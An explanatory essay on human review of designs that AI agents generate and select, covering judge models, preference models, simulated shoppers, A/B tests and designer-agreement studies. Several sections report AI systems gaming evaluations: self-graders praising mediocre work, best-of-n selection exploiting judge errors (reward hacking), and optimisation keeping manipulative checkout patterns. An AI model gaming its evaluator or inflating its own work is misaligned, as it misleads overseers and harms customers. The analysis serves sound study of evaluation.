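# Will humans keep reviewing the designs that AI agents generate and select?

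## What is the review step, and what is it for?

Design review means inspecting design work before customers or colleagues use it. A colleague, manager or client looks at a designer's draft and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. Before generative AI, each draft took a person hours or days to make, so reviewers usually had only a few to look at.

An AI agent is a model that can plan a task, use software tools such as a web browser, and carry out many steps without a fresh instruction for each one. Agents now produce large numbers of designs, which can be screens, graphics, advertisements, product concepts or anything else that serves a purpose for users or an organisation. Increasingly, they also choose among their own results. In the review step, a person inspects an agent's output and can approve, change or reject it before anyone uses it. This step serves several purposes, and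 whether it will last depends on what they are.

### One checkout page, forty variants

Suppose an online shoe shop finds that many customers fill a basket and leave before paying. A manager asks an agent to redesign the checkout page. She wants fewer abandoned baskets, a page that works on a phone, and the shop's existing colours and typefaces.

The agent writes 40 variants as working web pages, which differ in whether they use one screen or several steps and whether they open with a guest option or a login. It opens each page in a browser, tries to buy a pair of shoes, and scores the page against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. If 28 variants break or score badly, the agent discards them. It revises the remaining 12, scores them again, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition, such as a spending limit or several rounds without a better score. This cycle of generating,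 evaluating and revising is called an agentic loop. The agent then presents three pages to the manager, having ruled out the other 37 on criteria she may never have read.

The shop and its numbers are invented, but an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a similar loop for web pages. It used one agent to generate a page and another to evaluate it, because agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The evaluator clicked through the live page, scored it on overall coherence, originality, technical craft and usability, and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the page or started again in a different style. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

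Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. That is one person's taste, and the work dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so newer models may do better. Still, it is direct evidence that a loop can end on a different page from the one a person would pick.

A person could enter the checkout loop at four points. First, the manager sets the brief and, if she wants, the rubric. Even one phrase in the rubric can influence the designs. When the Anthropic engineer's criteria included a phrase about "museum quality", the pages drifted towards one particular look. Second, she could choose a direction partway through, once the 12 surviving variants fall into a few families. This would also let her catch abrupt changes in the design. In one of the Anthropic runs, for the website of a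 Dutch art museum, the generator had a polished dark landing page by the ninth round, then discarded it in the tenth and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. A museum might welcome that change, but a shoe shop would want someone to notice a similar change to its checkout before the next round. Third, she can approve the result. Fourth, once the page is live, she can monitor sales and complaints and restore the old page if they get worse.

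The process has two review steps, choosing a direction and approving the result. In both, a person inspects output before customers see it. The brief is written before there is any output to inspect, and monitoring happens after customers have seen it. People who say that humans will "stay in the loop" could mean any of these four steps, so they could be right even if a shop drops both review steps, as long as a person still writes the brief and monitors the result.

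### Four jobs in one glance

When the manager opens the three finalists, she may be doing up to four jobs at once, probably without separating them.

A reviewer can catch defects, such as an address form that rejects any postcode with a space in it, or a phone keyboard that covers the "Pay" button. Whether something is a defect doesn't depend on who is looking, and a test can often expose it. An Anthropic engineer gave this job to an evaluator agent when moving from single pages to whole applications. Early versions found real bugs but judged them minor and approved the work. After several rounds of tuning, the evaluator caught many more, though it still missed some in features deep in the application.

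She can choose among acceptable options. If all three pages work, someone or something has to pick one. Agents can already make this choice with judge models, which are general AI models instructed to score or compare outputs, or with preference models, which learn from recorded human choices to predict what people would prefer. A shop with enough visitors could also show each page to a third of them and compare the sales.

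She can judge strategic fit: how well a design serves this one organisation's aims, market position, customers and constraints. Imagine that the best-scoring page has a large button for paying in instalments. It works, it looks good, and it would probably reduce abandoned baskets, which is what she asked for. But the shop has built its name on telling people to buy one good pair they can afford. The page has no flaw that a stranger could find, and she should reject it. Andrew Hogan of Figma, which makes the most widely used design software, described the general problem on the podcast AI and Design. Someone takes on part of a colleague's job and the result looks about right. Then the structure of the information turns out not to work, and a business or governance problem appears that nobody had considered. A graphic designer in research by Adobe (2026) made a related claim about years of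 knowledge of the subject and of what the stakeholder will like. (What a stakeholder likes and what serves the organisation are different things, of course, and a reviewer can be good at guessing one and bad at the other.)

The remaining job is to take responsibility for the design. If a new page hides a delivery charge until the last click, or shuts out customers who use a screen reader, somebody has to answer for it to the customers, the company's directors or a court. Design teams do not seem to have settled who. UserTesting, which sells user-research software and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed 183 designers about their work in 2026 and reported that accountability for decisions made faster with AI was fragmented and unclear. Taking responsibility is also uncomfortable when the work is hard to check, and 47% of the designers said that AI-generated work "sounds right, but is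 hard to verify".

Machines could take over these jobs at quite different times. In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2026) argues that AI masters design tasks in order of how easily people can verify the results. By this rule, AI would master finding defects in the checkout page first, since a script can try to buy shoes a thousand times overnight. Choosing among working pages would come later, because sales figures take days or weeks to arrive. Judging strategic fit would take longer still, because the harm from the instalment button might show up after two years as a weaker reputation, which would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that had happened to the shop.

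Responsibility does not belong in that sequence, because it is not a prediction that a machine could make more accurately. A person can also be responsible for a design without inspecting it. A shop owner is responsible for orders that other people pack, and a manager could be responsible for a checkout page she never opened. So a company might keep a named person responsible and drop the inspection, or keep the inspection mainly so that person feels able to sign off on the design.

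Anthropic's evaluator agent, a machine reviewer, caught meaningful problems throughout a build with Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it still helped on the hardest parts but was unnecessary on tasks the generator could now handle alone. The engineer concluded that every component of such a system encodes an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions become outdated. Human review rests on the same kind of assumption when its purpose is to catch defects, pick winners or judge fit, but not when its purpose is to make somebody answerable. Whether review will survive is therefore a separate question for each of these four purposes, and the same shop could reasonably answer yes to one and no to another in the same year.

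### How much a person looks at

Review also varies in how much of the output it covers. At one end, a person must approve every item before it goes live. At the other, the agent's selection goes straight to customers without review, though people may still write the brief beforehand and watch the sales afterwards.

In between, a person reviews samples or exceptions. A sample is a share of the outputs, ideally a random one, that the shop uses to estimate how well the loop is doing overall. An exception is an output flagged by a rule or a low confidence score, for example any page that changes how a price appears. Reviewing exceptions focuses a person's time where someone expects trouble, but it misses pages that are wrong in a way nobody anticipated and that the agent scored with high confidence, so a shop might want a random sample as well.

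UXmatters' *Next-Gen Agentic AI in UX Design* (2026), a practitioner's guide, divides agent autonomy more finely, into suggest-only, assistive, semi-autonomous, and fully autonomous levels. It recommends setting the level separately for each kind of task, in a table that also tracks the time saved and how often people had to undo the agent's work. Under its recommendations, a person should approve high-risk actions, and the agent should pause on ambiguous cases and pass them to a person with the full context. The shoe shop could then approve every checkout page, review a sample of its banner advertisements, and let the agent crop product photographs without review.

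### How far design teams use agents

Most people who design software now use agents for something. *AI in UX*, published by the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group in October 2026, surveyed 521 practitioners in user experience (UX), the field that deals with how people use products. Of these, 66% used at least one agentic tool at work. About half used a general agent for multi-step tasks, and about half used an agent that writes code or builds apps. Agentic AI use varied widely by type of employer. It was 85% at startups, 69% at large enterprises, 42% in government and 36% at nonprofits.

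Designers' output has also moved closer to the finished product. Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 900 designers, found that weekly use of AI for design tasks rose from 54% to 91% in a year, and that half the respondents had shipped AI-generated code to production. Designer Fund and Foundation Capital's *Craft* (2026), a chapter of the same study, reports that 68% of designers at early-stage companies had shipped such code, compared with 33% at publicly traded ones. Both publishers invest in startups, and their sample may lean towards enthusiasts. But UX Tools (2026) is consistent with their findings, since 38% of its 1,478 respondents used the coding agent Claude Code every week. At Figma, the share of surveyed designers who build fully functional prototypes with AI rose from roughly 10% to 61% in one year, according to Hogan's colleague Shane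 Johnson.

*AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (Emami, 2026) compared 337 designers from 40 countries and regions across the four phases of the Double Diamond, a standard description of design work (Discover, Define, Develop and Deliver). Its statistical model predicted that 87% of UX and interface designers use AI in Define, where a team settles what the problem is, and 44% in Develop, where it works out solutions. This seems at odds with Figma's 61%, but the samples and questions differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is real. The result still suggests caution about taking "91% use AI weekly" to mean that agents make the designs.

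None of these figures measures how often an agent picks the winning design. A designer who asks a coding agent to fix one button counts as a user of agentic AI, and so does a team that runs a loop like the shoe shop's. A survey of 217 practitioners, conducted in early 2026 by Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi of the Universidad Nacional de Colombia, is a better clue to how much reviewing designers do. Nielsen (2026) reports in *UX Roundup* that 71% of respondents spent significantly more time evaluating, filtering and curating AI output than creating original work. Among advanced users, the figure was 91%.

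Designers have reason to look closely at what AI produces. In Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech*, 62% of designers named inconsistent or unreliable output as their biggest challenge with AI. The same article describes design teams that build agentic workflows so that colleagues who are not designers can produce on-brand work from the company's approved components. In such workflows, designers apply their judgement to the components and the rules, and may never see the individual results.

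### Two positions

Designer Fund holds that human judgement becomes more valuable as AI makes it easier for anyone to produce interfaces. In its view, designers contribute empathy with users and a sense of what to build and what to leave out. Hogan makes the more practical argument that a large number of prototypes need to be compared, which takes expert judgement.

By contrast, Nielsen (2025) wrote in *When Humans Add Negative Value* that the "human in the loop" approach "must die or be drastically reduced", because people increasingly make the machine's results worse. In June 2026 he expected AI to judge quality by 2030, leaving people to decide what to make and to win over their colleagues.

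In *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, Addy Osmani (2026) takes a middle position for software. He argues that people's judgement moves to another place in the process and that the factory still has an owner. Nielsen's view is closer to this than his slogan suggests. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, he gives AI the job of picking the best alternative, which he calls taste, and reserves for people the decision about what deserves a user's time, which he calls opinion. The instalment button on the checkout page could fall under either, because it is one of three alternatives and choosing it is also a decision about what kind of shop this is.

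## How do agents choose among designs without a person?

The shoe shop's agent cut 40 checkout pages to three, and it could have based its choices on a judge model, a preference model, simulated customers or real customers' purchases. A team can also use these methods in sequence, since a model scores a page in seconds and a live test takes weeks. Each method gives the agent a number for each page, and the agent keeps the pages with the highest numbers.

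### Scoring against a rubric

A judge model takes a rubric and a design, usually as a screenshot or a live page, and returns a score for each criterion, often with a written critique. A script can check some criteria instead. Automattic's *Design Writing* (2026) describes how the company behind WordPress.com checks interface text that agents write. A script catches 47 banned words and 33 banned patterns, and a person decides the doubtful cases. Judge models are for criteria that no script can check, such as whether the colours suit one another.

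*Agentic Design Review System* (Nag, Joseph and colleagues at Adobe, 2025) describes a system for evaluating posters, flyers and banners, modelled on academic peer review. A coordinating agent first looks at the design and decides which reviewers it needs. Some reviewers check every design for basics such as alignment, overlap and spacing. The coordinator creates others to suit the particular design, for example to assess its style or how it groups related items.

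The system also searches a library for similar designs to show the reviewers. It treats each design as a network whose points are the title, pictures and blocks of text. The links between points record how far apart they are and how much their content differs. The system then looks for designs whose points and links both match. For a poster with badly grouped text, it therefore finds other posters with the same problem, not just ones that look similar overall. A model also describes the design element by element, so the reviewers don't depend on the picture alone. Each reviewer rates the design on its own criteria and suggests changes. The coordinator then removes repetition, resolves contradictions and writes a summary with scores and suggestions.

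One test used 71 designs with yes-or-no labels for five flaws, such as too many fonts. The model GPT-4o on its own got 62.9% of the labels right. Adding similar examples raised the figure to 64.6%, and adding the written description raised it to 67.3%. Splitting the work among specialist reviewers completed the system and raised the figure to 75.3%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. On 700 banners and posters with human ratings, the full system's scores correlated with people's at 0.72 for alignment, 0.83 for overlap and 0.75 for white space, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Adobe Research's *Agentic Design Review System* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives only the 0.83 for overlap. The system improved least on GPT-4o in that category, since GPT-4o alone reached 0.78.

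GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might need less of this help. A bigger limitation for selection is that the system reviewed designs one at a time, and Nag and colleagues did not test whether it could pick the best of several designs for the same brief.

Rubric judges are often too generous. Anthropic's engineer found that moving evaluation to a separate agent did not fix this by itself, but that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The engineer gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, and put more weight on coherence and originality because Claude's pages already did well on craft and usability. Such reweighting matters for any selection, because legibility can't help an agent choose among 40 checkout pages if they all get full marks for it.

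### Learning from designers' choices

A rubric has to describe good design in words, but much of what designers know is hard to express that way. A preference model learns from their choices instead. Each training example contains a short description of what someone wanted and two designs, one of which a designer preferred. Training adjusts the model until the preferred design scores higher by some margin. The trained model then takes a description and a single design and returns one number, without reasons.

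*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to collect such pairs. An AI model wrote 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions, and an older scoring model kept the eight it rated highest. Then 21 designers at Apple spent about ten minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: choosing between two pages, writing comments on a page, drawing boxes on it with a note attached to each, and editing it in design software. Six researchers then picked the page they preferred in each of a sample of the resulting pairs, without knowing which was supposed to be better.

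| Feedback | Items collected | How it became a pair | Researchers agreed | Effect on a page generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | The chosen page beats the other | 49% | Slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | An AI model revises the page from the comments, and the revision beats the original | 57% | Little or no gain |
| Annotations | 181 | The same, but each note points to a particular part of the page's code | 64% | Largest gain |
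| Edits | 64 | The designer's version beats the original | 76% | Clear gain |

Ranking is the task closest to selection, and on that task the researchers agreed with the designers no more often than they would have by chance. The pairs were hard to rank because the scoring model had already removed the obviously bad pages, but an agent's finalists have also been filtered. If professionals disagree this much about two decent pages, a preference model has little consistent taste to learn from, and collecting a thousand more rankings may not help.

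Each edit took about three and a half minutes, while designers made almost five rankings a minute. But the two pages in an edited pair differ in exactly what the designer wanted to fix. Annotations probably did best overall because they were nearly three times as numerous as edits and still fairly reliable.

To improve the page generator, Wu and colleagues then used the preference model to score about 400,000 new pages, 32 for each description. They trained the generator with the top-scoring page for each description as the good example and a random one as the bad example. With a preference model based on just 181 annotated screens, their best generator beat GPT-5 in blind comparisons. The judges were six members of the research team and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the result supports the value of a small amount of expert feedback more than it shows that the method would beat today's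 best models.

A preference model tends to fail on designs unlike those in its training data. The 21 designers who gave feedback had seen only decent pages, so the team had to add pairs that included poor ones to cover the generator's full range of output. The model also scores one still image, so it would not detect that a checkout form rejects a valid postcode. And it learns the taste of the people who gave the feedback. These designers all worked at one company and had no reason to care whether a shoe shop encourages customers to borrow.

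### Simulated users

A third method is to test designs on AI agents that act as customers. With *AgentA/B* (2025), an experimenter supplies two working versions of a website, a task such as buying a particular product, the behaviour to measure, and a description of the population. The system writes a persona for each agent, divides the agents into two balanced groups, and gives each group one version. It then reports the difference in behaviour between the groups, as an ordinary A/B test does with real visitors.

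Shopify, which hosts online shops, built a simulation that bases its personas on each shop's own visitors. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sorts past visits into groups and turns them into shopper profiles, with traits such as price sensitivity and how much someone looks around before buying. For each shop, 600 agents browsed both versions of the site in a real browser. Across 50 shops that had tested a new visual theme on real customers, the simulation correctly predicted in 77% of cases whether more or fewer people would put something in their basket. A run took about five minutes. Accuracy fell to 44% without the shopper profiles and to 42% without a memory of earlier steps, largely because agents kept repeating the same steps.

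How one asks the simulated customers also makes a large difference. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon showed pictures of the variants from 40 past tests to 935 personas (*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, 2026). When the personas saw both variants together and rated each out of ten, they got the direction of the result right in 15 of 20 tests of clicks and 16 of 20 tests of subscriptions. When they rated the variants separately, they got 8 and 9 right. Personas based on film reviews did worse than the original ones, getting 13 and 12 right when they saw both variants together.

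Two other Amazon researchers are much more sceptical. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests with 1,000 agents per test, each modelled on a real customer who had taken part. The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. But always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the real tests were so noisy that a rerun would have agreed with the original only 69% of the time. The simulator also leaned towards predicting improvements, which helps when most past results were positive. Hut and Masoero therefore do not count the 70% as clear evidence that the simulator could tell good variants from bad. The simulator also greatly exaggerated effect sizes, apparently because simulated customers respond more decisively to a new banner than real ones do.

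The teams used different kinds of tests, which helps reconcile these results. Benomar and colleagues dropped tests without a clear outcome, and Li and colleagues chose shops with many visitors and substantial visual changes. Hut and Masoero's tests mostly had small effects. The most likely explanation is that simulated users can detect large differences but not small ones. If so, they would be useful for discarding the worst of 40 pages but much less useful for choosing among the last three.

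AI personas typically fail by representing the wrong customers. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which covers twelve industry cases, switching the AI model left the main conclusions largely unchanged, but changing details of the personas changed the results. Hut and Masoero warn that a company screening ideas with personas could discard designs that help customers the model portrays badly, such as infrequent visitors.

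Training a model on people's real answers helps it predict how they would judge a design. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict how particular people had answered questions about interfaces. When asked how someone would rate a website's looks from 1 to 9, the model gave the exact answer 43.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.5 without such training. The model works from screenshots, so it misses problems that appear only over several steps, such as trouble recovering from an error.

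### What a better judge is worth

A simple formula shows how much any of these judges can add. Suppose that, among the designs for one brief, true quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves (more exactly, are jointly normal) with a correlation of r, and that quality has a standard deviation of s. A design that scores z standard deviations above average will then, on average, exceed the average quality by r × z × s.

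If the agent always picks the top score out of n, that score will be e(n) standard deviations above average, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Hence:

Average gain over a random pick = r × s × e(n)

For 16 designs, e(n) is about 1.77. A weak judge with r = 0.2 gains 0.35 s, which corresponds to a design better than about 64% of those the generator makes. A strong judge with r = 0.8 gains 1.41 s, which corresponds to a design better than about 92%. A perfect judge would gain 1.77 s, so r is also the share of the possible gain a judge captures.

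Generating more designs helps, but slowly, because e(n) rises only from 2.16 for 40 designs to 3.24 for 1,000. Picking from 1,000 designs with r = 0.2 gains 0.65 s, while picking from 16 with r = 0.4 gains 0.71 s. So a team with a weak judge should usually improve the judge before generating more designs. If the agent's 40 pages are nearly identical, the spread s is tiny and it hardly matters who chooses.

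The r in this formula is the correlation among designs for the same brief, which can be much lower than the one people usually report. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the top score captured 21% of the possible gain. (The formula would predict 27%, which is fairly close given that real scores don't follow neat bell curves.)

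The overall figure was higher because some prompts generally got better answers than others, and the judge's scores reflected that. Similarly, a judge might correctly rate most museum websites above most tax forms and still be no help in choosing among 40 tax forms. Nag and colleagues report correlations across hundreds of different banners and posters, so their results don't show how strong the correlation would be among variants of one poster.

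Part of Landesberg's problem was that the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in two-thirds of comparisons, which left the choice to chance. When it had to compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain instead of 21%. Some of those pairs were easy, and the advantage was less dependable with four candidates. Still, the result fits what Benomar and colleagues found when simulated customers saw two variants together. Larger groups seem to be harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents and found that they were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound piece of work from several flawed ones than when they compared two.

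### Designs that exploit the judge's errors

According to the formula, generating more designs never hurts, but this assumes that scores track quality as well at the very top as in the middle. In practice, the highest score in a large batch may belong to an excellent design or to one that the judge badly overrates, and a larger batch gives the agent more chances to find an overrated one. Researchers call this problem reward hacking.

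Suppose the shop's rubric gives points for signs that payment is secure, and one page in 100 has so many security badges that it gets a top score but looks like a scam. The chance of at least one such page is 15% among 16 pages, 33% among 40 and 95% among 300. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that whether selection finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces it and how many candidates one draws.

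The clearest recent experiment comes from robotics, where researchers can control the judge's errors exactly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm that generated up to 75 possible movements at each step and used a physics simulator to select the most promising. With an accurate simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. With deliberate errors in the simulator, selection still helped on average, but the share rose only to 47.0%.

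On some tasks, however, having more candidates made the results worse. When object positions in the simulator were wrong, the robot successfully handed over a soda can in five of ten attempts with five candidates, but in one of ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they show the effect strongly, and ten attempts is a small sample. But they also counted the decisions that selected an unsafe movement the simulator had predicted to be safe. In one comparison, these rose from 95 to 161 as the number of candidates increased from five to 75. No selection rule that relies on the simulator's predictions could have excluded these movements.

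They report that earlier work found the same pattern in language models, where true quality first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers scrambled only a judge's highest scores and found that always choosing the top-scoring candidate was especially risky. One remedy is to choose at random among high-scoring candidates, favouring those with higher scores. In the robot experiment, this raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points for two kinds of simulator error and by about one point for the third.

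An agentic loop may be more vulnerable to the judge's errors than picking the best of n designs, which can only return something the generator would have made anyway. In a loop, the generator revises to satisfy the judge's critique, so the revisions can steer the design towards those errors instead of reaching them by chance. Anthropic's engineer noticed that pages became more complex over the rounds as the generator responded to feedback. That may be one reason a version from the middle of a run sometimes looked better than the last.

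The formula also doesn't account for the judge's origin, though a judge may favour work from its own family of models. If every candidate comes from the same generator, an equal bonus for all of them doesn't affect which one is chosen. The bias matters in a mixed batch, such as one where a human designer's page competes with 39 from an agent. The engineer's evaluator tended to be generous towards AI-made work in general, which would put the designer at a disadvantage.

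Shared blind spots are worse, because they remain even when all the candidates come from one model. A judge that tends to miss the same mistakes the generator tends to make will be weakest on the flaws it most needs to catch. When the engineer had Claude agents plan, build and test an app for making video games, the app gave users no hint that they had to create characters before they could fill a level. The engineer attributed this to a gap in the model's understanding of how products work, which all three agents shared. A judge from another company might have caught the problem, unless it had been trained on much the same material.

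A team can check for these problems if it knows the true quality of some candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using those candidates to estimate how quality changes up the judge's ranking, and limiting the number of candidates when the top ranks stop being better. The team has to measure true quality without relying on the judge, which for a checkout page means using either people's opinions or customers' behaviour.

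### Live experiments

In a standard A/B test, a website randomly assigns visitors to one of two or more versions, measures something such as the share who buy, and adopts the winner. A bandit algorithm shows the better-performing version more often while the test is still running, but keeps trying the others. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) compares its method with both approaches. The comparison includes a bandit that uses what the site knows about each visitor to predict how likely they are to click, so different visitors can see different versions.

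An agent can run the whole cycle. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes one that proposes strategies for recommending items to users, a task that differs from designing pages but has the same structure. Each round tested the new strategy on 10% of real traffic against an equally large control group, using measures such as orders, clicks and watch time.

Real customers don't share a language model's blind spots, but there are seldom enough of them to test every design. Suppose 3% of the shoe shop's visitors buy something, and a better page would raise that to 3.3%. By the usual rule of thumb, the shop needs more than 50,000 visitors per page to detect the difference reliably, so testing all 40 pages would take over two million. A judge that needs fewer visitors therefore has to make the first cuts. Even large tests can mislead when the effects are small, as the 69% agreement between reruns in Hut and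 Masoero's data suggests. Picking the best of many noisy results also tends to overstate how good the winner is. Li and colleagues add that tests expose real customers to bad designs, which leads shops to try small changes instead of bold ones.

A live test also measures only what the shop chose to count, averaged over all visitors. A new page might raise the purchase rate from 3% to 3.3% for most visitors but be impossible to use with a screen reader. If 1% of visitors use one, the overall rate still rises to about 3.27%, and the new page clearly wins the test.

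Some harm appears only after a test has ended. The button for paying in instalments could increase completed purchases in a four-week test, with missed payments and regrets coming later. To detect these delayed effects, the shop could keep a small group of customers on the old page for a year and compare their returns, complaints and repeat purchases with those of customers who saw the button. This comparison could still miss damage to the shop's reputation, because customers in both groups talk to each other and read the news. If the shop becomes known for encouraging debt, sales may fall in both groups, and the difference between them, which is all the experiment measures, could stay the same.

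Sales figures, like other ways of judging designs, have errors that agents can exploit over many rounds of selection. Li and colleagues warn that automatic optimisation of shop pages could reinforce manipulative designs that raise short-term sales but harm customers. If hiding the delivery charge until the last click increases completed purchases, and nothing in the test counts against it, an agent that keeps whatever sells best will keep the charge hidden, even without intending to manipulate anyone.

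## How well do models judge the quality of a design?

In a loop like the shoe shop's, a judge model usually discards most of the pages before any customer sees them. It is more useful if it discards fewer good ones, but nobody can measure design quality directly, so researchers mostly compare a judge's choices with those of professional designers, who often disagree with each other.

### Ten designers and four image models

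Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured that disagreement in *TASTE*. They gave four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) briefs for posters, flyers, logos, presentations and social media posts. Two separate panels of five professional designers then compared the results two at a time, without knowing which model had made which. The resulting dataset is called the designers' TASTE dataset in this reference.

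The first panel judged aesthetics on five criteria: overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy (whether the most important things stand out most), colour harmony, and the craft of the typography. The second panel judged how well each design followed its brief, on four criteria: overall preference, colours, the position of each element, and whether the requested text appeared correctly. Each criterion had its own 80 briefs, with four designs per brief. Each brief therefore gave six pairs of designs to compare, for a total of 480 pairs per criterion and 4,320 overall. Each pair received five votes.

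Zhu and colleagues used three measures to check that these votes were not just noise. The first was how similarly two designers ranked the same four designs, on a scale where random rankings average 0 and identical ones score 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for correct text.

The second measure was how lopsided the votes were. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs and split 3–2 on 47%, whereas five people voting by coin toss would be unanimous on 6% and split 3–2 on 63%.

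The third measure was how often a panel's majorities were circular, meaning that the panel preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce at least one circle in 21% of briefs. Rival camps with different tastes would produce more, and a weak shared taste with a lot of individual variation would produce fewer. The designers' rates on the nine criteria ranged from 6% to 15%, although only four were clearly below chance on their own. A weak shared taste therefore explains the votes better than rival camps do.

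The designers' agreement was therefore real but modest. The vote splits imply that two designers on the same panel chose the same design in about 58% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues applied the same measures to older datasets and found that professional designers agree about graphics roughly as much as members of the public agree about sushi.

### How ready-made judges scored

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine existing judges on how often they picked the design that most of the panel preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

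Six of the nine models were general models that accept images and have publicly downloadable weights: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, plus Gemma 3, Kimi-VL and InternVL3.5. They scored between 50.9% and 53.9%. The other three were built specifically to score images. HPSv2.1, trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, scored highest of the nine at 54.3%. PickScore scored 52.2% and LAION-Aesthetic 49.9%.

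The general models' main problem was that they often chose by position. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the images swapped the second time, and got half a point if it chose a different design each time. Gemma 3 picked the same position both times in 44% of pairs, and Kimi-VL in 87%. When a model did choose the same design both times, it agreed with the panel in 55% to 66% of cases, so these models had some ability to judge design. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL were less biased by position, but their overall scores were hardly better.

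The nine models included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the largest general model had about 33 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 54% therefore describes models that a company could run on its own hardware, and is weak evidence of how well the best available models judge designs.

### Five designers and ten pairs of posters

No judge can reliably predict the majority verdict of a panel, because that verdict is partly luck. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare judges with a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%, which is how often one expert agrees with the panel's majority. A score of 54% is less poor against that ceiling than against 100%.

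To see where this number comes from, suppose five designers vote on ten pairs of posters, for 50 votes in all. They are unanimous on two pairs, split 4–1 on three, and split 3–2 on five, which is close to the real proportions.

| Split | Pairs | Votes that match the majority of all five | Votes that match the majority of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
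| 3–2 | 5 | 15 of 25 | 7.5 of 25 |
| Total | 10 | 37 of 50 (74%) | 29.5 of 50 (59%) |

The third column gives the published ceiling, which overstates how much the designers agree with one another because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would match their majority about 69% of the time.

The last column removes that advantage by comparing each designer only with the other four. This changes nothing for the lopsided pairs. But in a 3–2 split, each of the two designers in the minority faces a 3–1 vote against them, while each of the three in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, which counts as half a match. Coin-tossers now score 50%, and the designers score 59%, or 60% with the exact proportions from the dataset.

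A judge model has no vote on the panel, so the fairest comparison is with a sixth designer. Based on the vote splits, a sixth designer from the same pool who voted independently would agree with the majority of the original five about 62% of the time. By that measure, the best ready-made judge was about eight percentage points behind another designer, not 20.

A judge could also do better than any one designer by learning what designers prefer on average. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a judge would score 76.7% if it was right on every 5–0 and 4–1 pair and guessed on the rest. They suggest treating scores above 78% on this dataset as a likely sign of an error, such as test answers leaking into the training data.

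### A small judge trained on designers' votes

Zhu and colleagues also trained their own preference model. They used an existing model, unchanged, to convert each brief and image into a list of numbers, then trained a much smaller network to predict the designers' votes from those numbers.

Their first version scored each image separately and chose the one with the higher score. Its accuracy was 58.3% on pairs held back from training, and changing the network's size and other settings made almost no difference. A second version took both images as input together, so it could learn rules that depend on how they differ, such as preferring the one with legible text when the other's is garbled. This raised accuracy to 61.1%.

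Measured against the published ceiling, the small model remains 13 percentage points short. Measured against a sixth designer, it has nearly caught up, which is a striking result for a model trained on the votes of ten people. (It may be slightly flattering, since 61.1% was the best of several versions on the same held-back pairs.)

The model's errors were different from a designer's, though. On pairs where the designers split 3–2, it agreed with the majority 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for a sixth designer. On unanimous pairs, it agreed with the designers only 65% of the time, compared with about 73% for a sixth designer. Because it misses about a third of the clearest cases, it could pass a poster that almost any designer would reject, even if its average accuracy looks respectable.

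### One reviewer is also a noisy instrument

Disagreement between designers limits a judge model's score, and it also limits the value of a single human reviewer to a company. If two designers agree on 58% of pairs, replacing one with the other would change the winner in the other 42%. Agreement may be only a little higher for interfaces. In DesignPref, an earlier dataset that Zhu and colleagues cite, 20 designers compared interface designs and agreed at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

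The formula for the value of a judge also applies to people. If quality means what designers would prefer on average, the agreement among designers in the TASTE dataset implies that one designer's judgement correlates with quality at roughly 0.5. A single reviewer would capture about half of the possible gain from choosing among a batch of designs, and averaging the rankings of five designers would capture nearly 80%. These estimates assume normal distributions and treat every departure from the average as error, though some of it may be a legitimate difference in taste.

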